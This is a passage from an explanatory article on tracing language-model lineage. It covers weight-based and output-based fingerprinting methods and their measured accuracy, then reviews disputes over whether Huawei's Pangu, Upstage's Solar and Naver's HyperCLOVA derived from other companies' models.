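For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool's estimates were 37%, 35% and 29%. It still did not classify Monarch as a merge, because two of the parents were so alike, and the merging method added so much noise, that an ordinary fine-tuned sibling might have fitted about as well.

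An investigator has to supply the list of possible parents, and a bad list gives misleading answers. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool some of the model's more distant ancestors but not Monarch, it attributed 44% of the model to one of them, a figure that does not describe how the model was made.

### Separating derivatives from distilled models

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, tested whether a single score could tell a model's derivatives from students distilled from it.

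Most language models consist of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the model's running representation of the text. A typical block computes its correction with two matrices of weights, one leading into the hidden units and one leading out. Thakur and Khoury multiply them:

*M* = *W*(out) × *W*(in).

Each entry of *M* is a sum over all the hidden units. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the units leaves *M* unchanged and there is no need to match them up.

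Training tends to build up the diagonal of *M* in every model, related or not. To remove this common pattern, Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry. If *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the diagonal averages −2, and subtracting it leaves the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The result, scaled to a standard length, is the block's "centered residual signature". The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching blocks. Subtracting the diagonal average cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015 in one comparison.

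The main benchmark used small models with the architecture of GPT-2, about 30 million weights each, trained on simple children's stories:

| Second model | Pairs | Average score | Range limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 6 | 0.999 | lowest 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then combined | 3 | 0.998 | lowest 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | lowest 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 | lowest 0.855 |
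| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | highest below 0.005 |
| Independent model | 21 | 0.003 | highest below 0.005 |

The separation is complete, but the distilled students did not imitate their teacher very closely. They chose the same next token as their teacher 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. A closer imitator would presumably also score near zero, since the method does not use outputs, but the experiment includes no such model.

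In Thakur and Khoury's tests on public models, Llama 2-7B scored 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with CodeLlama, which had undergone much more additional training. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. The gap is large, but a formal p-value based on seven comparison models can't be lower than 1/8. Zhu and colleagues' tests provide much stronger statistical evidence because they don't need unrelated models for comparison. Thakur and Khoury's method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it could not have compared Llama 3.1-8B with Llama 3.2-3B.

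### Which model came first

None of the scores described so far shows which of two related models is the parent, or whether they are siblings. An investigator may learn the answer from release dates, but uploaders often publish models long after making them, and some never publish the parent.

One early idea was that training makes weights larger, so the model with the smaller weights should be the parent. *Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) found that this rule picked the parent correctly in 89% of pairs from the Llama 2 family but only 58% from the Llama 3 family, where guessing would get 50%. A method called MoTHer connects the models whose weights are closest and infers which is the parent from how many extreme values the weights contain.

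*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets much better results by adding a third member of the family, called a witness. If models had only two weights, the parent might be at (0, 0), one child at (3, 0) and another at (0, 4). From the parent, the directions to the two children are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are partly aligned, so their cosine is 0.6. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. In real language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child.

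Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 models in 16 families. With a single witness, it identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, compared with 76.9% for the weight-size rule and 74.4% for MoTHer's rule. Averaging over every available witness raised the figure to 99.4%. The mistakes occurred when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when the two had changed in similar ways. The true figure may differ a little, because the correct answers came from Hugging Face's unverified records.

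Telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% (the average of the success rates for the two kinds of pair). The method also assumes that the models are already known to belong to one family, and it can't be used on a family of only two models.

### Reconstructing a family tree without the weights

Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover whole family trees, including the direction of each link, from token probabilities alone. Their method, TRACE, doesn't use weights, so it can test for common descent among models whose weights are unavailable.

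Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to the correct answers in the training examples, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. Compared with its true parent, a model should have improved on just one task, the one its developer used to make it. TRACE measures the change in average log-probability on each task and gives each candidate parent a score:

score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall).

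Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The base model also has another child, fine-tuned on summaries. With invented numbers, the possible parents of the translation model compare as follows:

| Candidate parent | Change in maths | Change in translation | Change in summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model (the true parent) | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
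| Base model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Summary model | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The main version, TRACE-Edge, calculates these scores for every ordered pair of models and finds the tree with the highest total. It is less reliable when one task has a much larger effect than the others. If the mathematics training had raised the first figure for the base model to 1.4, the base model would score 0.9, higher than the true parent. Ogawa and colleagues found much larger effects from mathematics than from other tasks.

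They tested TRACE on 25 trees that they built themselves, with seven or nine models in each. The figures below are the share of models assigned to the right parent:

| Method | With the actual training examples | With similar, unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set, a version that lists the tasks each model has learned | 84% | 50% |
| Comparing the models' top predictions | 62% | 51% |
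| Assuming every model came directly from the root | 32% | 32% |

When the investigator had the training examples, both versions of TRACE clearly beat the alternatives. Without the examples, TRACE-Edge was only slightly better than comparing the models' top predictions, and it found just 23% of the parents on trees that began with Llama 3.1-8B. In these tests, the investigator already knew the root. When TRACE-Edge had to guess the root as well, it found 71% of parents with the training examples and 48% without. The investigator also has to know every task used for fine-tuning and have access to every model in the tree, including the intermediate ones.

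Those conditions might hold for a company checking its own contractor's work, but they would rarely hold for a collection of strangers' models on Hugging Face. If the weights are available, there is little reason to use TRACE, since a simple method based on the distance between weights recovered every link in all 25 trees. That method did not show which model in a linked pair came from the other, but this can be worked out once the root is known.

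### Closed models and distillation

For the leading closed models, only the developers and any auditors they let in can run the weight-based tests. An auditor comparing two companies' models would need both sets of weights, although the published result could be a single p-value. Everyone else has to rely on the models' outputs.

These tests count a distilled student with its own random start as independent of its teacher, so they can't reveal distillation even with full access to the weights. Model names can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues list DistilGPT2 as related to GPT-2 by weights, although its name suggests a purely distilled model. Their second test gave the pair a value of about 10⁻⁶³.

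Some models, such as Zephyr, are fine-tuned from one model and also trained on the outputs of others. A test of Zephyr's weights can confirm that it descends from Mistral 7B, but not that it learned from OpenAI's models.

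## Estimating lineage from what a model writes

Outsiders who don't have a model's weights can still send it prompts and compare its replies with those of other models. A fine-tuned model usually keeps many of its parent's tendencies, such as which word it is likely to write next in a given sentence. Models trained on the same text can also share these tendencies, so it is hard to tell from replies alone whether a similarity comes from fine-tuning or from shared training text.

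### How PhyloLM measures similarity

In PhyloLM, the method borrowed from population genetics, Yax and colleagues treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible continuation as an allele (a variant of a gene). They then measure the similarity of two models with a formula that geneticists use for populations:

S = Σ *p*₁*p*₂ / √(Σ *p*₁² × Σ *p*₂²),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the same continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all prompts. The similarity S is 1 if the models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never write the same thing. The distance between the models is

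D = −ln S.

Take a single prompt with two possible continuations, "mat" and "sofa". Model A writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, model B with 0.6 and 0.4, and model C with 0.1 and 0.9. For A and B,

S = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) / √((0.8² + 0.2²) × (0.6² + 0.4²)) = 0.56 / 0.595 = 0.94,

so the distance is 0.06. For A and C, the similarity is 0.26 / 0.747 = 0.35 and the distance is 1.06.

The choice of prompts matters. Every model will complete "May the force be with" in the same way, so that prompt can't distinguish between them. If a prompt is too open, no two models will give the same continuation, and they will all look unrelated. Yax and colleagues looked for prompts between these extremes. They took lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and a collection of computer code, and cut each line off after 20 to 100 characters.

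Models also divide text into tokens differently. One may write "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den", so PhyloLM compares the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token.

Researchers have to estimate the probabilities from repeated replies, and too few replies make models look less alike than they are. If model A gives one reply 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two of its replies to the same prompt would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With one reply to each of many such prompts, A would therefore have a similarity of about 0.68 with itself. With 32 replies per prompt, the similarity rises to 0.99. After trying various settings on five small OpenAI models, Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 replies each, or 4,096 requests per model.

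### From distances to a family tree

The obvious way to build a tree is to join the two closest models, then the next closest, and so on. This goes wrong when some models have changed much more than others. In the following invented example, W and X are siblings, and so are Y and Z, but developers have fine-tuned X and Z heavily:

| Distance | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
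| X | 0.5 | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |

The closest pair is W and Y, which are not siblings. They are close only because neither has moved far from its parent.

PhyloLM uses a standard method from genetics called neighbour joining, which corrects for this by taking into account how far each model is from all the others. Each pair gets a score:

score = (*n* − 2) × (distance between the two) − (total distances of the first) − (total distances of the second),

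where *n* is the number of models. W's distances add up to 1.4, X's to 2.0, Y's to 1.4 and Z's to 2.0. The score for W and Y is 2 × 0.3 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −2.2, and the score for W and X is 2 × 0.5 − 1.4 − 2.0 = −2.4. The method joins the pair with the lowest score, so it correctly chooses W and X (or Y and Z, which also score −2.4). It then replaces the pair with a single point that stands for their ancestor, recalculates the distances and repeats the process.

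The resulting tree shows which models belong together but not where its root is. Choosing the root is a separate, less reliable step.

### What PhyloLM got right and wrong

Yax and colleagues first tried PhyloLM on five members of the Mistral family. NeuralHermes and H4rmoniousAnthea both come from OpenHermes 2.5, TenyxChat and MedChat come from OpenChat 3.5, and DocsGPT comes from Zephyr. With the mathematical prompts, PhyloLM recovered the whole tree, including the root. With the code prompts, it grouped the models correctly but misplaced the root. The result is encouraging, but the test was small. Five models can form only 15 unrooted trees of this kind, so a random guess would be right one time in 15.

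The full study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Most clustered by family, and the Llama models also separated by version and size. Among the closed models, versions of GPT-4 formed two very different groups, one from before November 2023 and one from that month onward. Yax and colleagues infer that OpenAI made an important change to its training around that time, but PhyloLM can't show what it was.

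Distance alone can misidentify a model's closest relative. Falcon-7B, for example, was closer to Falcon-40B, a larger model that the same developer trained from scratch, than to its own fine-tuned version.

Yax and colleagues also used PhyloLM similarities to predict models' scores on six well-known tests, each time leaving one family of models out of the calculation and then predicting that family's scores. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68. This could be a way to estimate a new model's abilities with little compute, but it also means that the similarities partly reflect ability, which makes them less reliable for estimating lineage. Two strong models from different developers may look related because both complete a line of mathematics correctly.

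Chat services cause a more serious problem because they add text around the prompt, which makes the model reply to a message instead of continuing a passage. Given a scrap of a web page ending in "Close", Llama 1 and Llama 2 both continued with "vote", but GPT-4 began its reply with "I'm". The investigator is then comparing responses to different prompts, which in genetic terms are alleles of different genes.

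Yax and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's output through Mistral's chat service was not similar to the same model's output when completing plain text. When they put all their models into one tree, the chat models fell on a single branch and most of the family structure among them disappeared. Prompting every model in a chat format might help, but developers train their models on different formats, so the comparison could still be unfair.

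### Later methods and the access they need

More recent methods compare other parts of a model's behaviour. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the meaning of whole replies, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses one-word answers to trivial questions, and *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical procedure for choosing among many possible ancestors.

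| Method | What the investigator compares | Access needed | Requests to the model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | First four characters of a continuation | Text, from an exact prompt | 4,096 |
| LLM DNA | Meaning of whole replies | Text | 600 |
| Single-token fingerprints | One-word answers | Text, from a model that answers without reasoning first | Up to 1,200 |
| Stemma | Multiple-choice answers | Text from the suspect, token probabilities from the possible source | 160 |
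| Model Provenance Sets | Next tokens or whole replies | Text from the suspect and every candidate | 100,000 |

For LLM DNA, Wu and colleagues give each model 600 questions from six public datasets. A separate program turns each reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for replies that have similar meanings, so "holiday" and "vacation" count as nearly the same answer. The researchers join each model's 600 lists and compress the result with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between models.

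The test of LLM DNA used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 pairs chosen at random from 305 models. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. LLM DNA reached 0.992, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM and 0.606 for assuming that models from the same organisation are related. The choice of questions hardly mattered, since prompts made of 100 random words still gave an AUC of 0.987.

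Two models picked at random from such a large collection usually differ in developer, size and training data, which made the comparison easier. The high AUC shows that LLM DNA can tell related models from randomly chosen ones, but not that it can tell a related model from an independent one trained on similar data.

Single-token fingerprints rely on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The full set of questions also covers letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for $34.44 in total.

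For each model, Bruckner then found the other model with the most similar answers. The two belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The method is better at checking whether a service is running the model it advertises. Bruckner measured the difference between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of the same model's answers typically differed by 0.14, and answers from two different models by 0.46. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, each occurs 7.3% of the time.

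The answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, differed from those of an open Qwen model by 0.141, about as little as two halves of one model's answers differ from each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. By contrast, a model that Nvidia openly derived from Llama 3.3 was closer to several Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy training after pretraining can overwrite the signs of a model's descent.

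The company running the model can also affect the result. Of 34 pairs of services that claimed to run the same model, ten differed more than some pairs of different models do. Quantization or an updated version could explain this. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some important closed ones, because the reasoning changes how they arrive at the word.

### Choosing questions that only relatives answer alike

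Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the problems with chat formats by reducing each reply to a choice among four options. "B", "The answer is B" and a paragraph that ends by choosing B all count as the same answer.

Stemma then selects the questions that best distinguish the possible source from other models. It starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU and keeps those where the source clearly prefers one option and gives the same answer when the options are reordered. It drops every question that the source answers correctly, because unrelated models often give the correct answer too. From the rest, it keeps the best 40, favouring questions where an unrelated model does not share the source's wrong answer.

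This selection has a large effect. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its own fine-tuned version 32 times and with the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, it agreed with its fine-tuned version 39 times and with the unrelated model 10 times.

On 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of related ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled variants, so a high score doesn't show how two models are related.

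Zhang and colleagues also tested Model Provenance Testing, an earlier method that counts how often two models choose the same next token. Its AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text but 0.556, close to guessing, when each model received prompts in its recommended format. Published accuracy figures may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method will work on a commercial chat service. Stemma's AUC was about the same in both conditions.

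With a 1% false-alarm rate, a search through 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. Someone who knew where the questions came from could also train a copy to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they warn against using Stemma as the only basis for attributing a model or taking action against its developer.

### A guarantee for a list of candidates

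An investigator often has many possible ancestors to check, and more than one may be genuine. Qiu and colleagues start by measuring how far the suspect model's replies are from each candidate's on many prompts. Their null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally far from the suspect. To test it, they shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt and count how often a candidate stands out by chance as much as the closest one does in the real data.

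If this rarely happens, they move the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the others. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out. The finished list is the Model Provenance Set.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough prompts, the list will contain every true ancestor with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. They tested this on 455 models with up to three billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

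This guarantee protects against missing ancestors but not against false accusations, because any list satisfies it when the suspect has no ancestors among the candidates. A second proof shows that the list will probably contain exactly the true ancestors, but only if each of them is closer to the suspect than every candidate that isn't an ancestor.

The p-values also mean something different from those in the weight-based tests, where the null hypothesis is that the two models are independent. Here a small p-value means that one candidate is unusually similar to the suspect, which could result from either shared training data or descent.

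### Independent models that look like relatives

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a real danger. EleutherAI trained two versions of Pythia-1.4B independently, one on the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, so they learned from much the same text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often various models chose the same next token as the first version:

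| Compared with Pythia-1.4B | Derivative? | Share of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A version fine-tuned for chat | Yes | 0.82 |
| The separately trained version | No | 0.80 |
| A version fine-tuned on software documentation | Yes | 0.77 |
| Ten models from other developers | No | 0.49 to 0.65 |

The independent model was more similar to Pythia-1.4B than one of Pythia-1.4B's real derivatives was, so no similarity threshold could have separated the derivatives from the other models. Model Provenance Testing, which compares a pair against a set of unrelated models, would have given the two independent versions a p-value of about 0.00001 and classified them as related.

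More prompts would not solve this problem, because they would only measure the similarity more precisely. The similarity is real, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues point to a comparable result in earlier research, in which the first version of Mistral 7B was more similar to another version, which they describe as independent, than to any model fine-tuned from the first.

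The objection applies more directly to Model Provenance Sets than to Stemma. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included three Qwen families with similar designs and training, and Stemma still did well, although those families probably share less training data than the two Pythias do. Model Provenance Sets relies on the condition that a model's true ancestors are always closer to it than other models are, and the Pythia case violates that condition.

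In practice, output similarity is most useful for raising suspicions about lineage. When a supposedly new model closely resembles an existing one, shared training data is usually a plausible explanation, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for an outsider to rule it out.

### Testing for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a lineage test that shared training data can't skew. Developers normally shuffle their data before pretraining, so a model trains on the passages in random order. It tends to retain recent passages slightly better than earlier ones. Its final weights therefore contain a faint trace of the order, which models made from those weights inherit. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

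A separately trained model may have learned from exactly the same passages, but in a different random order, so its writing should not favour the passages that came late in the first model's training.

To run the test, the investigator samples passages from the first model's training data, finds the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether passages from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. The investigator measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which Zhu and colleagues also used in their weight-based test.

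As in membership inference, passages that any model finds easy to predict can hide the effect, so the investigator can subtract the log-probability that an independent reference model gives to the same passage. In this invented example, the suspect really is a derivative:

| Passage | Place in training order | Suspect's log-probability | Reference model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | 1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
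| Recipe | 2 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| Chess game | 3 | −3.8 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| News story | 4 | −2.3 | −2.5 | +0.2 |

The correlation between the training order and the suspect's own figures is −0.4, because the licence is easy to predict and the chess game is hard. The correlation with the differences is 1.

Real correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the investigator needs many passages. With a million passages, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction, so 0.01 would be very strong evidence.

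The reference model should resemble the suspect as closely as possible without being related to it. In one comparison, the p-value for a Pythia model was 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the model's separately trained twin. Such a twin is therefore the most useful reference here, although it is the kind of model that misleads similarity tests. Few closed models are likely to have one available.

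### Results of the training-order test

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. In three of the test's clearest failures, the fine-tuned model had become much worse than its parent at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid its descent had also damaged it.

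The test also handled the two independent versions of Pythia-1.4B correctly. They had p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 when tested against each other's training order. Six other models trained on neither order all had p-values above 0.1.

The test also found an apparent error in the public record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for that training order, but about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the full Pile. EleutherAI had probably uploaded the wrong model under that name. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so some of them may have matched it with the wrong data.

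The test also gives some information about direction, which a similarity score does not. A model can carry traces of a training run only if that run influenced it, so a parent should show no trace of the data used later to train its child. But two siblings would both show traces of their parent's training. The published tests cover fine-tuned and averaged models. A distilled student might in principle pick up some of the pattern from its teacher's replies, so a small p-value may not rule out distillation.

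An investigator with text-only access can also run the test, by giving the model the start of each passage and checking whether it writes the next token correctly. With three million passages from OLMo-7B's training data and one reply to each, the p-value was 0.00016, and with four replies to each it fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. This was a test of OLMo itself, so testing a heavily fine-tuned derivative would probably take more passages. A chat service that adds its own text to the prompt would presumably weaken the signal further.

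Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that auditing a commercial model would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, which would usually be enough for a p-value below 0.001. This is more than Bruckner's 21 cents per model, but much less than the cost of a lawsuit.

Two approaches try to identify a model from text alone, without prompting it. The first looks for phrases the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needs at least hundreds of thousands of tokens. The second repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. With the second approach, 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B gave a typical p-value of 0.0014. But in experiments on very small models, it stopped working once someone had fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1% as much data as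 the original training used.

### The need for a training record

The training-order test requires a record of which passages the model saw and when. Researchers can run it on Pythia and OLMo because those models' developers published that information. For a closed model, only the developer can run it. OpenAI could check whether a rival's model descends from one of its own, provided it kept the records, but an outsider could not use the test to find out whether two closed models are related.

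A developer would not have to publish everything, because the test remains valid on a random sample of the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only the part it is willing to reveal, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. Others could then check the result without learning about the developer's licensed or private sources.

They would still need to know that the order was genuine. Someone making a false accusation could sort the passages by the probability the suspect model gives them, from lowest to highest, and present the result as the original training order, which would produce a perfect correlation. The record is therefore much more convincing if the developer can prove that it existed before the suspect model did.

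The strongest evidence that outsiders can get from a model's outputs depends on knowing the order of its training data, which few developers publish and which developers can lose. Even for OLMo 1.7, a model from one of the most open projects, the order of the second pass through the data was not available. Kuditipudi and colleagues had to use the first pass, which had left a weaker trace, and so needed five million passages instead of one million.

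## Public disputes over where a model came from

People who publicly accuse a company of copying a model have relied on simple comparisons of weights, on names left behind in software and on records of customer accounts. They have rarely used the formal tests described in the last two sections.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei publicly released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an unnamed author, posting as HonestAGI, put *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the paper with the 0.927 correlation mentioned earlier, on the code-sharing site GitHub. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, which means expanding its weights into a larger model. According to Dunya News' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the paper also accused Huawei of violating copyright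 and making false claims about its investment in training. HonestAGI also cited a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the division did say it had used other developers' open-source code under the usual rules. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse the code for someone else's model and still train new weights.

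The correlation is harder to dismiss, because it is well above the range that Bin Adil and Aamir later reported for unrelated pairs. But HonestAGI's method reduces each layer to the spread of its weights, so it compares very few numbers. A later dispute in South Korea showed how unrelated models can match on such numbers.

The Decoder reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an internet archive kept a copy. The dispute ended without an independent finding, though one was possible because both models' weights were public and the second of Zhu and colleagues' tests can compare layers of different sizes. Huawei could also have released a series of checkpoints from random weights to the finished model.

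### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The South Korean government is funding the development of national AI models, partly in case American or Chinese companies raise their prices or withdraw their licences. The main condition was that teams design and pretrain their models from scratch rather than fine-tune foreign ones, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. Five teams entered the first round, and a company could lose its place if its model was found to derive from a Chinese one.

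On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one of the entries, Solar Open 100B from the company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, keeps the numbers passing through a model within a steady range, and its weights set how strongly the model amplifies each of them.

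Upstage held a public briefing the next day. Digital Today reports that about 70 people from government and industry attended and about 2,000 watched online. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, showed training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, the model's loss started high and fell gradually while its MMLU scores rose. This is good evidence that training began from random weights, because a model that began with GLM's weights would normally have predicted text well from the start.

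Kim's other arguments were weaker. Solar's tokenizer has 196,000 entries and shares about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the other model's, whereas Kim said that tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. This doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can replace a copied model's tokenizer. Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights are only about 0.0004% of the model and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. But Ko's comparison hadn't covered those other weights, so it couldn't show whether they differed.

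On 3 January Ko apologised, explaining that the project's national importance had seemed to justify going public before checking further (The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*). Two weeks later the science ministry passed Upstage in the first round. It passed Upstage again in the second round in August (The Asia Business Daily's *LG, SKT, and Upstage Advance in IAFM Phase 2*, 2026).

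### Why unrelated models can look alike

Ko's company, Sionic AI, then published a revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains the false alarm. Most of a model's weights are a mixture of positive and negative numbers, so the cosine similarity of two unrelated sets is close to zero. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so two unrelated sets point in roughly the same direction and have a high cosine similarity even if their patterns differ.

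Suppose one model has the LayerNorm weights 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another has 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The patterns are exact opposites, but

cosine = (0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99) / 3.02 = 0.987.

Pearson correlation avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average first. That leaves −0.1, 0, 0.1 for one model and 0.1, 0, −0.1 for the other, so their correlation is −1.

If the weights in each list typically differ from that list's average by 20%, and the two patterns of variation are unrelated, the cosine is about 1 / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.96. Ko's 96.8% was therefore an ordinary result for two independent models.

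Sionic AI confirmed this by adding two models whose origins were not in dispute. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE independently. For each pair, the table gives the figures for the layer with the highest cosine:

| Pair | Related? | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
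| Solar and Phi | No | 0.99 | about 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | No | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

Cosine similarity hardly separates the related pair from the others, but Pearson correlation separates them completely. Two lists of 4,096 weights would typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance, so 0.02 is no sign of a connection.

Sionic AI checked whether the fine-tuning had changed the LayerNorm weights, since the match between GLM and INTELLECT-3 would mean less if it had left them untouched. It found that more than 90% of those in the first three layers had changed, though only very slightly.

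Another check needs no additional models. If Solar came from GLM, Solar's tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth. Position made almost no difference. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other combinations, and the average Pearson correlations were 0.013 and 0.011.

Pearson correlation can also mislead when applied to the wrong numbers. Sionic AI noticed that the overall size of the LayerNorm weights grows with depth in both models. In one of each layer's two sets of these weights, it rose from about 10 to about 70 in Solar, and from tens to between 100 and 140 in the GLM family. Correlating those sizes layer by layer would probably give a high figure because both rise, even though the patterns inside the layers don't match. HonestAGI's comparison of Pangu and Qwen also used summary figures for each layer, so a shared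 trend could have produced some of its 0.927 correlation.

The revised analysis removes Ko's evidence for descent but doesn't prove that Solar is independent. Someone could copy a model and reset its LayerNorm weights, which are a tiny fraction of the total. Sionic AI acknowledges that these weights alone can't settle the question and recommends fingerprints such as HuRef. All four models were on Hugging Face, so outsiders could have tested the rest of the weights without Upstage's help.

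### Naver's borrowed encoder

Within days, Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company, faced a similar accusation. It concerned the vision encoder of HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the component that converts images into a form the language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the encoder's weights closely matched those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family, by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The high Pearson correlation made this evidence much stronger than Ko's.

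Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder and called the choice sound engineering. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve passing signals to a brain that Naver had built itself. The encoder reportedly contained about 12% of the model's weights. SemiAnalysis reports that Naver also used an audio encoder from the Qwen family, but notes in the company's defence that the encoders are separate neural networks.

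The ministry didn't accept this. On 15 January it eliminated Naver for failing the independence standard, although Naver had passed the benchmark tests. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* quotes the ministry as saying that developers may use proven open-source technology but must at least initialise the weights themselves and then train the model. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that the ministry found Naver had instead fine-tuned and used some outside weights.

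By then the two sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a model is "from scratch" if one of its parts isn't, which can't be settled by testing the model's lineage. If the entry had included a list of the model's components and their sources, the question would have come up before the evaluation began. In June Naver announced its own encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP (*Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026).

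### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

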